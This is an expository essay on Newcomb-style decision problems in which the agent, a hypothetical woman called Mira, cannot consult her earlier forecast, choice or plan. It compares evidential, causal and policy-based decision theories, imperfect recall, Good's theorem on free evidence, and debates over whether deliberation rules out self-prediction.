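# Newcomb-type decisions when the agent has no record of its earlier prediction or choice

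## What is a Newcomb problem, and which record can be missing?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor guesses in advance what the agent will choose, and the amount of money the agent receives depends on both the guess and the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). Philosophers still disagree about what the agent should choose.

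In the usual version, someone else predicts the agent's choice. But an agent can also be its own predictor. The contents of a box may depend on its earlier forecast of its own choice, a choice it has already made once, or a plan it settled on. What should the agent do if it no longer remembers that forecast, choice or plan? No single literature treats this question under one name. The ordinary problem comes first here because the main theories of choice disagree about it even when the agent has forgotten nothing.

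### The two boxes and the two answers

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent, put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents after that.

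| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right with probability R, and the agent knows R. According to Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the problem works only if R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two, and if nothing the agent knows about itself changes the probability that the prediction is right, given the act. Without the second condition, the agent might have good reason to think itself an exception, so it could not simply use R in its own calculations.

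Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, boil this down to choosing the act with the best news value. To learn that one had left the $1,000 behind would be good news, because it would mean that the opaque box is probably full. The sums are:

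- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which comes to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing is worth more when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, it would be 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

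Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can reach back and alter the box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability, p, that the million is there, whichever act is under consideration:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

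Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, and the difference does not depend on R. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* because it pays more in each column of the table.

But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student does not study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. When *Scientific American* ran the problem in 1973, many readers objected to two-boxing on similar grounds, saying that the state of the box is not independent of the act. In a reply printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick imagines someone who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that inclines its bearers towards scholarship and kills them in their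 middle thirties. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because the son's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but does not affect it.

So correlation between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside. One-boxers should explain how the opaque box differs from the father case. Nozick adds that two-boxers should also explain why the father case is so clear and the box case is not. Of the first 148 letters from his correspondents, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the setup. Several readers said they would try to resolve on one box if the predictor acted after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both if it acted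 before then.

The strongest argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them also grant that a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, but insist that the act of one-boxing is still irrational. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. With an accurate enough predictor, EDT makes people richer than CDT if switching them from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand with the usual payoffs.

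Policy-based theories build this concern with dispositions into the choice itself by judging an act by the general policy or decision procedure it belongs to. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and to pick the output that would have the best results wherever something computes or models that function. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working on the same sum. If the agent's reasoning ends in "one box", then an accurate model of that reasoning ended there too, and the box is probably full. So the agent takes one box, without needing to have bound herself beforehand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions, and uses the word "updateless" for theories that select the whole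 map before taking any observation into account. Selecting the map in this way is one of the two ideas behind the updateless decision theory that Dai proposed in 2009. When the agent can see the prediction, MacDermott and colleagues find that EDT joins CDT in taking both boxes, while functional decision theory still takes one.

### Four things the agent may be unable to consult

In every standard version, the agent has no record of the predictor's output. Sjölander draws no causal arrow from the prediction to the act because an agent who is unaware of the prediction cannot respond to it. The agent can also lack a record of their own past, in at least three ways. The examples below, all about a woman called Mira, illustrate them.

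The missing record can be the predictor's output. Suppose a psychologist interviews Mira on Monday, guesses whether she will take one box or both on Friday, and fills the opaque box to match. On Friday Mira knows how often the psychologist is right, but not what he guessed.

An agent with no record of the prediction can sometimes still work out what it was. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle on a game show asks a contestant only one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Neal concludes that she is not facing a proper Newcomb problem, since her position is essentially that of someone looking at two transparent boxes.

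The missing record can be the agent's own forecast. On Monday Mira gives her honest estimate of what she will do on Friday, and an assistant fills the box to match it. By Friday she has forgotten what she said.

Here R measures how well Mira knows herself, where before it measured how well a stranger could read her.

The missing record can be of the agent's own earlier choice. Mira played the game last month but cannot remember whether she took one box or both. The assistant assumes that people repeat themselves and fills this month's opaque box according to what she did last month.

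Letting Mira play twice departs slightly from the usual rules. Neal's conditions would probably exclude repeat players, because someone who expects another round has a motive to appear to be a one-boxer. The example should therefore assume that Mira learnt of the second game only after finishing the first.

The missing record can be of the agent's own plan. In January, Mira chooses a rule for any Newcomb problem she may face and tells the assistant, who fills the box in June according to that rule. In June, she remembers that she chose a rule but not which one.

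Losing the record of a plan differs from losing the record of a choice because the planned act is still ahead. Last month's choice has already been made, but Mira can still keep or break her January plan. Without the record, she may do either without knowing it.

Predictions and decisions are easy to confuse because each gives a person a view of what she will do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, distinguishes them by what that view rests on. A prediction rests on evidence of what is likely, and a decision rests on the agent's reasons for acting. In one of the paper's cases, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer in a psychology experiment, which lets them control his thoughts and behaviour. They tell him that they plan to send him for a walk around campus at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will go. His prediction may be excellent,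 but it rests on what the scientists told him rather than on any reason of his own for taking a walk.

If Mira has forgotten a plan, she can go over her reasons again and perhaps reach the same plan she made in January. But the reasons for taking one box help her recover a forgotten forecast only to the extent that she expected, on Monday, that they would persuade her.

### Forgetting a choice and never having known a fact

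Game theorists say an agent has *perfect recall* if it remembers all its own past decisions and observations, and *imperfect recall* if it has lost some of that information. For example, someone might set an alarm, wake in the dark and not remember what time she set it for. *Perfect information* is a stricter condition, in which the agent also knows everyone else's past decisions and observations.

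The standard Newcomb agent has perfect recall and imperfect information. She never saw the prediction, so there is nothing for her to forget. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, have a more homely case of the same thing. An autonomous taxi offers Alice a discount or not, depending on whether it has already made enough journeys to fill its quota. Alice sees the price but never the journey count. (Influence diagrams are graphs that show which facts an agent can see when it decides and what its payoff depends on.)

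Forgetting one's own choice has a different structure, which the same authors illustrate with variations on matching pennies. In that game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In the first variation, Bob must submit his move in advance and then confirm it on the day of the game. If his two moves disagree, he forfeits. On game day, Bob knows that he submitted a move but has forgotten which one.

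Suppose Alice shows heads and tails equally often. Then Bob breaks even when his two moves agree and loses when they differ, so his best strategy is to choose the same side both times, without randomising. But if Bob always chooses heads, Alice can stop mixing and beat him every time. If Alice favours one side, Bob's best reply is again a fixed choice that she can exploit, so one of them can always gain by changing strategy. Fox and colleagues show that this kind of forgetfulness can rule out a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) if each agent randomises separately at each decision.

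There is an equilibrium again if Bob may toss a coin once, before the game begins, and follow the result at both decisions. The diagram then needs an extra node with a link to each of his moves. Bob can forget his choice as long as he remembers his plan, which is a good reason to treat the two as separate records.

The journey count that Alice doesn't know in the taxi would have been the same whatever her way of choosing. Bob's forgotten move, however, resulted from his own way of choosing. His best rule for game day and his best rule for the advance move each depend on how he chooses at the other stage. He also has evidence that Alice lacks, because he knows his own habits. If he nearly always says heads, he has some idea what he submitted.

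In the second variation, both coins start heads up, and Bob decides whether to turn his over. When he sees heads, he cannot remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again. If he turns the coin after earlier choosing to keep heads, he receives a penalty of 2 and Alice a bonus of 2. Bob's forgetting is an example of *absent-mindedness*, the form of imperfect recall in which the agent cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision. An everyday example is being unable to remember whether you have taken this morning's pill.

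Formally, forgetful Bob has two decision rules, one for each occasion. Absent-minded Bob has a single rule, because the two occasions look the same to him, and any randomization in that rule happens independently each time. If he turns the coin with probability one half, he has a one-in-four chance of keeping heads first and then turning, the sequence that loses him 2. He can avoid this risk only by always turning or never turning, but then Alice can predict what he will do. The best-known example of absent-mindedness is a driver who cannot tell which of two motorway exits he has reached.

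Forgetful Bob knows that it is game day, and the only thing he doesn't know is what his earlier move was. By contrast, absent-minded Bob, when he sees heads, doesn't know whether he is making his first decision or his second. *Self-locating beliefs* are beliefs about which moment it is now or which copy of oneself one is. For example, a passenger who wakes on a train may know the whole timetable and still not know where on the line she is.

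This kind of uncertainty can arise without memory loss. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor could work only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends on how a mind functions and not on what it is made of, the simulated participant would also be conscious, and someone deliberating in front of the boxes could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Neal defends two-boxing in every realistic version of the problem, but holds that in this case, even under CDT, she should take one box.

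## Does losing the record change what each decision theory recommends?

Losing the record changes what EDT recommends but not what CDT recommends. A fuller version of the hypothetical example of Mira's forecast shows why.

On Monday an assistant asks Mira whether she will take one box or both on Wednesday. She writes down her honest forecast. The assistant puts money in the opaque box only if she forecast taking one box, then seals the forecast in an envelope. Mira's forecasts are right nine times in ten, whether she ends up taking one box or both. On Wednesday she knows all of this.

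Newcomb's problem arises here only if the agent honestly predicts her own choice. Suppose Mira knows on Monday that her answer determines whether the million goes in the box, and she wants as much money as possible. She will write "one box" whatever she expects to do, and on Wednesday she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Even EDT would tell her to take both, because her choice would no longer be evidence of what she had written. A bonus for accuracy would hardly help, because it would have to be large enough to compete with a million dollars, and a bonus that large would give her a reason on Wednesday to do whatever she had forecast. It is simpler for the assistant to describe the game on Monday as hypothetical, ask what she would do, and reveal on Tuesday that it is real.

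The example has three versions. In the first, Mira has to read her forecast before she chooses. In the second, the forecast is in a sealed envelope that she may open. In the third, the assistant has burnt the envelope and given her a drug that erases her memory of what she wrote. The assistant does this whatever the forecast was, because if only "two boxes" forecasts were burnt, Mira could infer her forecast from the missing envelope.

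| | Forecast read | Forecast erased |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | Both boxes | Opaque box only |
| Policy-based theories | Opaque box only, if it is full | Opaque box only |

### Reading the forecast

Once Mira has read her forecast, she knows what is in the opaque box, as if it were made of glass. Philosophers call this the transparent Newcomb problem. If she wrote "one box", she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If she wrote "two boxes", she is choosing between nothing and $1,000.

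CDT tells her to take both boxes, as it always does. To see why EDT now agrees, it helps to have the two theories in the form that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give them. Let A be an act and let K stand for the facts that the act cannot influence. Each theory works out how good A would be under each possible K, and then takes an average:

- EDT: the sum over K of Pr(K | A) × the expected value of A given K
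- CDT: the sum over K of Pr(K) × the expected value of A given K

The two formulas differ only in their weights. For Mira, K is whether the box is full. Before she reads anything, the probability of a full box is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both, so EDT's weights depend on the act. After she has read "one box", the probability is 1 whatever she does. The weights are then the same in both formulas, and so is the advice. The forecast is said to *screen off* her choice from the contents of the box, meaning that once she knows the forecast, her choice gives no further evidence about the contents.

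The accuracy figure also becomes useless to Mira once she has read "one box", because she is then certain that her forecast is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes two. She therefore no longer meets Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem.

Policy-based theories disagree with EDT here. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that when both boxes are transparent, followers of functional decision theory generally find the million in front of them, while followers of CDT and EDT find $1,000 and an empty box. The same goes for Mira. If she takes both boxes whatever she reads, the accurate forecast is "two boxes", and she usually leaves with $1,000. If she takes one box whatever she reads, the accurate forecast is "one box", and she finds the million nine times in ten. The tenth time, she takes an empty box and forgoes the $1,000.

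Mira could try to avoid that last loss by taking one box when the opaque box is full and both when it is empty, but this policy makes whatever forecast she wrote on Monday come true. Her accuracy then doesn't determine which forecast she made, and if she wrote "two boxes" she gets only $1,000. (If she did the opposite of whatever she read, no forecast could be right.) What a policy-based theory recommends for an empty box therefore depends on how she forecasts, so the table covers only the full box.

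In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of the students in an undergraduate class who favoured one box in the ordinary problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent. They argued that committing oneself to one-boxing makes it likely that the million will be there. EDT also recommends one box in the ordinary problem, but it recommends taking both when they are transparent, so few of these one-boxers were following EDT.

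### Erasing the forecast

With the envelope burnt and her memory gone, Mira again faces an ordinary Newcomb problem with R = 0.9. EDT again recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. CDT still recommends taking both.

Neither calculation mentions that she once knew the forecast. What counts is whether she can consult it now, and on that score a forecast she has forgotten is no different from a stranger's prediction that she never saw. (She may be better placed to reconstruct her own forecast than a stranger's, which would matter a good deal.)

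A partial memory of the forecast changes what EDT recommends only if such memories are almost always accurate. Suppose the drug leaves Mira with a dim memory of having written "one box", and that such memories match what she wrote 99 times in 100, whichever it was. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because taking both boxes would be some evidence that her memory is false. The probability that the box is full is about 0.999 if she takes one box and about 0.917 if she takes both, so one-boxing has the higher expected value by roughly $81,000. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, EDT would recommend taking both only if such memories were wrong less than about once in 8,900 times.

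### Should Mira open the envelope?

When the envelope is sealed but within reach, Mira can decide whether to have a record. Opening it seems like common sense, because looking does no harm and she would learn exactly what she is choosing between.

Good gave this piece of common sense a proof in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out what Good's theorem assumes. The agent maximises expected utility. When she learns something, her new probabilities are her old ones conditional on what she has learnt. The observation costs her nothing, it gives her exactly one of several mutually exclusive answers, and making it does not affect anything on which the success of her acts depends. Under these assumptions, looking first is never worse in expectation than choosing straight away. In symbols, with p for the possible answers and a for the available acts:

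Σₚ Pr(p) × maxₐ EU(a | p) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The agent picks the best act for each answer separately on the left side, but has to pick one act for all the answers on the right. The left side can't be lower, because she could pick the same act for every answer there too. Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that sets them state by state can raise at least as much, by its own measure, as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country, because it is free to impose the same regime everywhere.

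Their example of a decision is a $1 bet on a racehorse at even odds. Suppose a tipster is equally likely to name the horse as a winner or a loser, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a good tip and 20% of the time after a bad one. Overall the horse wins 45% of the time, so without the tip the bet loses 10 cents on average and it is sensible not to bet. Someone who hears the tip can bet only when it is good, and gains an average of 20 cents across good and bad tips. Tips too unreliable to change anyone's mind would be worth nothing, but they would do no harm.

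Under CDT, the envelope is as useless to Mira as the tip. She will take both boxes whatever it contains, so she has no reason to pay either to look inside or to avoid looking.

Under EDT she should leave the envelope shut. If she does, she will take one box, which is worth $900,000. If she opens it, she knows that she will take both boxes, whichever forecast she finds. If her forecasts are just as accurate when she looks, then nine times in ten she will find that she wrote "two boxes", so opening the envelope is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to the difference, $799,000, to keep the forecast sealed. By the same reasoning, she should welcome the drug, because losing the record is worth $799,000 to her.

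Isaacs and Levinstein describe a milder case, which they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1, and an agent who follows EDT pays. With the usual prizes, the most she would pay is (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy. If R is 0.6, she would pay up to $199,000. The maximum falls to zero at R = 0.5005, where EDT stops favouring one-boxing.

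According to Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent who maximises expected utility can depart from Good's theorem about maximising expected utility because Good's proof uses a single probability for each thing the agent might learn. An EDT agent may use a single probability only if each answer is as likely given that she looks as it is given that she does not look and performs any particular act. Mira's case breaks this condition. The probability of an empty box is 0.1 given that she leaves the envelope shut and takes one box, and 0.9 given that she opens it. Suppose she is already sure that she will leave it shut and take one box. Her current probability of a full box is then 0.9, and Good's formula would put the value of opening the envelope at $901,000. That is $800,000 too much, because the formula combines the probability of a full box if she does not look with the two-boxing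 she would do if she looked.

Pruss (2026) extends Good's theorem to the choice of whether to perform an experiment at all. When he uses EDT, he assumes that the case is not Newcomb-like, which excludes cases like Mira's envelope.

The price depends heavily on the assumption that Monday's forecast took the envelope into account. Suppose instead that Mira forecast only what she would do if she never saw her answer, and that opening the envelope is no evidence about what she wrote. She would have taken one box without looking, so the box is full with probability 0.9 even if she looks. Opening the envelope and taking both boxes is then worth $901,000, so EDT recommends looking, even if she has to pay up to $1,000 to do so. In general, EDT recommends leaving the envelope shut only if opening it would bring the probability of a full box below 0.899. In the original version, then, she avoids looking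 because it would be evidence that the box is empty.

### Is it irrational to pay?

To many philosophers, an agent who pays to stay ignorant is obviously making a mistake. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, call it a compelling position that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence before a decision. Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". The complaint has some force here. Suppose Mira pays the full $799,000:

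| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Pays, leaves the envelope shut, takes one box | $201,000 | −$799,000 |
| Opens the envelope, takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever is in the box, paying leaves her $800,000 worse off.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, objects to EDT on related grounds. He argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, and that EDT breaks this rule while CDT keeps it. Mira can foresee that if she takes one box and then opens the envelope, she will wish she had taken both, whichever forecast she finds.

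Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* states the rule precisely. The value an act has for the agent now should equal the average of the values it may have for her later, weighted by how probable each of them is now. Suppose Mira thinks it equally likely that she will take one box or both. Then the probability that the box is full is 0.5, and the rule values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 because it weights the later values by their probability *given that she takes one box*. So an evidentialist can reject Arntzenius's rule for the same reason she rejects CDT, which is that both use Pr(K) where she thinks Pr(K | A) belongs. She can still accept the weaker rule that, on the supposition that an act will later have a certain value for her, it has that value now.

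She can give a similar answer to anyone who cites Good's theorem against her. The theorem covers observations that are free and have no bearing on how well her acts turn out. She takes opening the envelope to be strong evidence that the box is empty, so in her view the theorem doesn't apply. A causal decision theorist will reply that opening the envelope is only evidence of a loss and doesn't cause one. This is the same disagreement they have about the original Newcomb problem.

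The table compares paying with opening the envelope and taking both boxes, which suggests another answer. On Wednesday morning, Mira would prefer a third option, which is to keep her money and be sure of taking one box whatever she learnt. Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point about Optional Newcomb. The agent pays to stop herself from later choosing an act that she now foresees will be worse, and she would not need to pay if she could bind her later self. They find this case less damaging to EDT than one of their own, in which the agent pays even though no later decision depends on it.

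Ahmed and Salow discuss replies of this kind on behalf of other people who would pay to avoid evidence, those whose dislike of risk conflicts with expected utility theory. One reply is that such people do not throw money away, because what they could supposedly have had for free was never available to them. Another is to judge the choice at each moment separately. Two people who each choose rationally can do worse than they could have done together, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and perhaps the same is true of one person at two different times. Ahmed and Salow neither endorse these replies nor regard them as decisive, but the first suits Mira's case quite well, because an EDT agent who opens the envelope cannot then take one box.

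Ahmed and Salow also propose replacing Good's theorem with the principle that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. Doing the same thing under every answer counts as one way of depending on it. Suppose Mira could program a machine to read the forecast and take the boxes for her. She could tell it to take one box in either case, so by EDT's standard the machine could not leave her worse off than the sealed envelope does. Opening the envelope herself gives her fewer options, because she will take both boxes whatever she reads. On this view, looking is advisable only when it lets the agent match her act to the facts in the way she now thinks best.

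Causalists, like evidentialists, sometimes prefer not to look at evidence. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes someone would take if she had no evidence in favour of either, and has put $1 in that box. A bystander then offers her a note naming the box with the dollar, and she is 90% confident that the note is right. If she ignores it, she gets the dollar for certain. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect only 90 cents, so CDT recommends leaving it unread. In a case from Ahmed and Salow, the observation itself is misleading. Someone glances at a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three positions she cannot rule out are even, so the glance makes her two-thirds confident that the number is even. She would do better to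 bet without looking, or not to bet at all.

These cases show that Good's theorem has exceptions under any of the theories, but I don't think they help Mira's case much. Her envelope contains the truth, whereas the clock misleads people. The person with the note leaves it unread because reading it would make her less likely to pick the right box, holding fixed where the dollar is. But reading the forecast makes Mira $1,000 better off, holding fixed what is in her box.

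Evidentialists may prefer to cite average winnings. Agents who leave the envelope shut and take one box average $900,000 before any fee, while agents who open it average $101,000. Schwarz objects that such comparisons are informative only if everyone compared faces the same choice, and that the two sides disagree about what makes choices the same. Ahmed, whose defence of EDT he is discussing, groups agents by the information they have when they choose. Schwarz groups them by the facts they can't control, so he would compare people with full boxes only with each other, and among them those who take both boxes get more. He concedes that neither he nor Ahmed has an argument for his own grouping that the other side would have to accept.

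The appeal to wealth is also awkward for EDT when Mira has to read her forecast. She then takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, while a follower of functional decision theory usually gets the million. Ahmed's answer, as Schwarz reports it, is that an agent who can see an empty box cannot foreseeably get a million by any choice, so EDT does not recommend anything foreseeably worse. But this answer relies only on what the agent can foresee after she has looked, while the averages that favoured leaving the envelope shut were taken from her point of view before she looked.

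Arntzenius has an example in which followers of CDT do better on average than followers of EDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Whichever she hears, EDT tells her to back the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore loses 70 cents a game on average, while a follower of CDT backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents. Without the predictor, EDT would also tell her to back the Yankees, so she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the prediction. Ahmed and Price (2012) reply in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* that the example is subtly incoherent.

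Paying to keep the envelope shut is best seen as a cost of EDT rather than of one-boxing in general. A policy-based agent who takes one box whatever she reads can expect $900,000 whether the envelope is open or shut, so she has no reason to pay to hide her own forecast. An EDT agent can take one box only while she doesn't know what she wrote, and a sealed envelope helps her only if she cannot work out its contents by thinking about herself.

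## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still deciding?

Mira's forecasts are right nine times in ten, so if she knew what she was about to do on Wednesday, she would have a good idea of what she wrote on Monday. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will take one box. Then the chance that she wrote "one box" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

But the 80% is a probability for something she has not yet decided. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no such probabilities for the options they are choosing between, and Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends much the same view. Levi holds that an agent making a choice should regard each option as a serious possibility and should not assign a probability to any of them. He does allow her to predict choices she will make later. On this view, Mira's forecast on Monday was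 acceptable, and the problem arises on Wednesday, when she tries to reconstruct it.

The ban covers the forecast too. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, points out that if an event is correlated with the agent's choice, a probability for the event gives her a probability for the choice. In Mira's case:

Pr(takes one box) = (Pr(wrote "one box") − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

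If she thinks it 74% likely that she wrote "one box", the formula gives an 80% probability that she will take one box, which on this view she is not supposed to have while she is still deciding. So the view implies that she also cannot say how likely it is that she wrote "one box", or that the opaque box is full, until she has made up her mind.

### The betting argument

The argument for the ban relies on a standard way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $45. Her *betting rate* for rain is 0.45, and on the standard account that is also her probability for rain.

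Now suppose that Mira follows EDT, so she prefers taking one box, and that someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she takes one box. Levi's argument then runs as follows:

1. Mira now has four options, because she can take one box or both, and can do either with or without the ticket.
2. At any price below $100, her best option is to buy the ticket and take one box. Even at $99 she comes out a dollar ahead.
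3. At exactly $100 she still loses nothing by buying the ticket and taking one box, so her betting rate for taking one box is 1.
4. If betting rates measure probabilities, she is certain that she will take one box.
5. If she is certain of that, taking both boxes is no longer a serious possibility for her, and so it is not one of her options.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice. An agent's only options would be the ones that are rational for her, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

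Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable, because principles of choice should at least sometimes rule out some options. He avoids it by denying that Mira has a probability for her own choice. He allows that she could have one without being incoherent, but says it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" that could not guide her decision.

In Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's version, an agent prefers act B to act A by 4 units of value. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A would bring her a net gain of 5, which outweighs her preference for B, so she buys it. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds but would gain her only 2, so she turns it down. Whether she bets depends on how much she would win and not on the odds, so she has no betting rate for A.

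### What the critics accept

Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, Mira may be willing to buy the $100 ticket and take one box, but she should not buy the ticket if she has any doubt that she will take one box, because she could lose $100 and has nothing to gain.

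Levi replies that the doubt does not arise in the example, because buying the ticket and taking one box is a single option that is, by assumption, in Mira's power. If she must judge the ticket separately from the boxes, she is not choosing between the boxes at that moment, and he never denied that she could predict her own choice then.

Rabinowicz concedes that people have no betting rates for their present options, because the offer of a bet can itself change what they are likely to do. He concludes that betting rates do not always measure belief. This seems the better conclusion, because a person can have a degree of belief before a bet is offered, even if the offer then changes it.

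He also looks for a bet that would not affect the choice, and one of his proposals is that the agent forgets the bet as soon as she has made it, so that it cannot give her a motive. On Monday, Mira could buy a ticket on what she will do on Wednesday and immediately forget it. The price she was willing to pay would show how likely she thought she was to take one box. The method fails if she has to choose the ticket and the boxes at the same moment on Wednesday, because she has no time to forget the bet.

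For that case Rabinowicz proposes a commitment. Mira agrees to trade a ticket at a fixed price without any idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the trade gives her no motive to favor either choice. Suppose her probability of taking one box is 80%, the ticket pays $100 if she does, and she judges the deal by the worse of its two expected results. At a price of $70 she would gain $10 on average as a buyer but lose $10 as a seller, so she refuses. She accepts only at $80, where she would break even on average in either role, so the price she accepts reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about which side of a bet they will be on.

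He answers Spohn's complaint that an agent's probabilities for her own choices have no use by arguing that they can save her effort. If an option looks unattractive and she thinks she is unlikely to choose it, she need not spend long considering it.

### Is Newcomb's problem still a decision?

Levi thinks his thesis implies that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of a choice given the prediction. EDT requires the probability of the prediction given the choice, which the agent can calculate from the accuracy only if she also knows how likely each prediction is. But the accuracy and the probabilities of the predictions together give her a probability for her own choice, which his thesis rules out.

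The description of Mira's case avoids this difficulty because it specifies how often her forecasts are right given what she ends up doing. Rabinowicz points out that a version of EDT can use such probabilities without assigning any to the acts themselves. CDT does not need probabilities for the acts either, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. Mira can therefore make every calculation her decision requires and still obey Levi's ban.

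She has to be careful about what else she claims to know, because it can fix the probability of her choice. Suppose that 90% of her "one box" forecasts and 90% of her "two boxes" forecasts come true. If her forecasts are also right 90% of the time given either act, Rabinowicz's equations have only one solution, in which her probability of taking one box is 50%.

### Are the probabilities missing or only suspended?

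Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the ban altogether. People who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. The ban would also make an agent's probabilities vanish when she starts to deliberate and return when she stops, although she may have learnt nothing at either moment. Hájek gives the example of choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, the ban would forbid him to have a probability for his wife's being worried. It would also put him in a worse position than onlookers, who may estimate what he will do although he knows more about his own mind than they do. (*DELIBERATION AND PREDICTION* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks.)

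Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, take a middle position. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but she has not reached a new figure. Her opinion is suspended, like an airport arrivals board while its flaps are still turning. Liu and Price regard deliberation as the same kind of process, in which an agent updates her view of what she will do. An onlooker can assign a probability to her choice because he is not the one doing the updating.

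They trace this to what philosophers call *transparency*. Someone who is asked whether she thinks it will rain normally looks at the sky, not into her own mind. Likewise, an agent who wonders what she will do tends to end up thinking about what to do.

Liu and Price allow that Miss Marple may still remember the 75% as a record of what she used to think. Similarly, if Mira remembers expecting on Tuesday to take one box, she need not rely on that expectation while she is reconsidering, but it is still evidence of how she was thinking the day before. On their view, she can use her old opinions about herself to reconstruct her forecast, but her present leanings are too unsettled to provide a figure.

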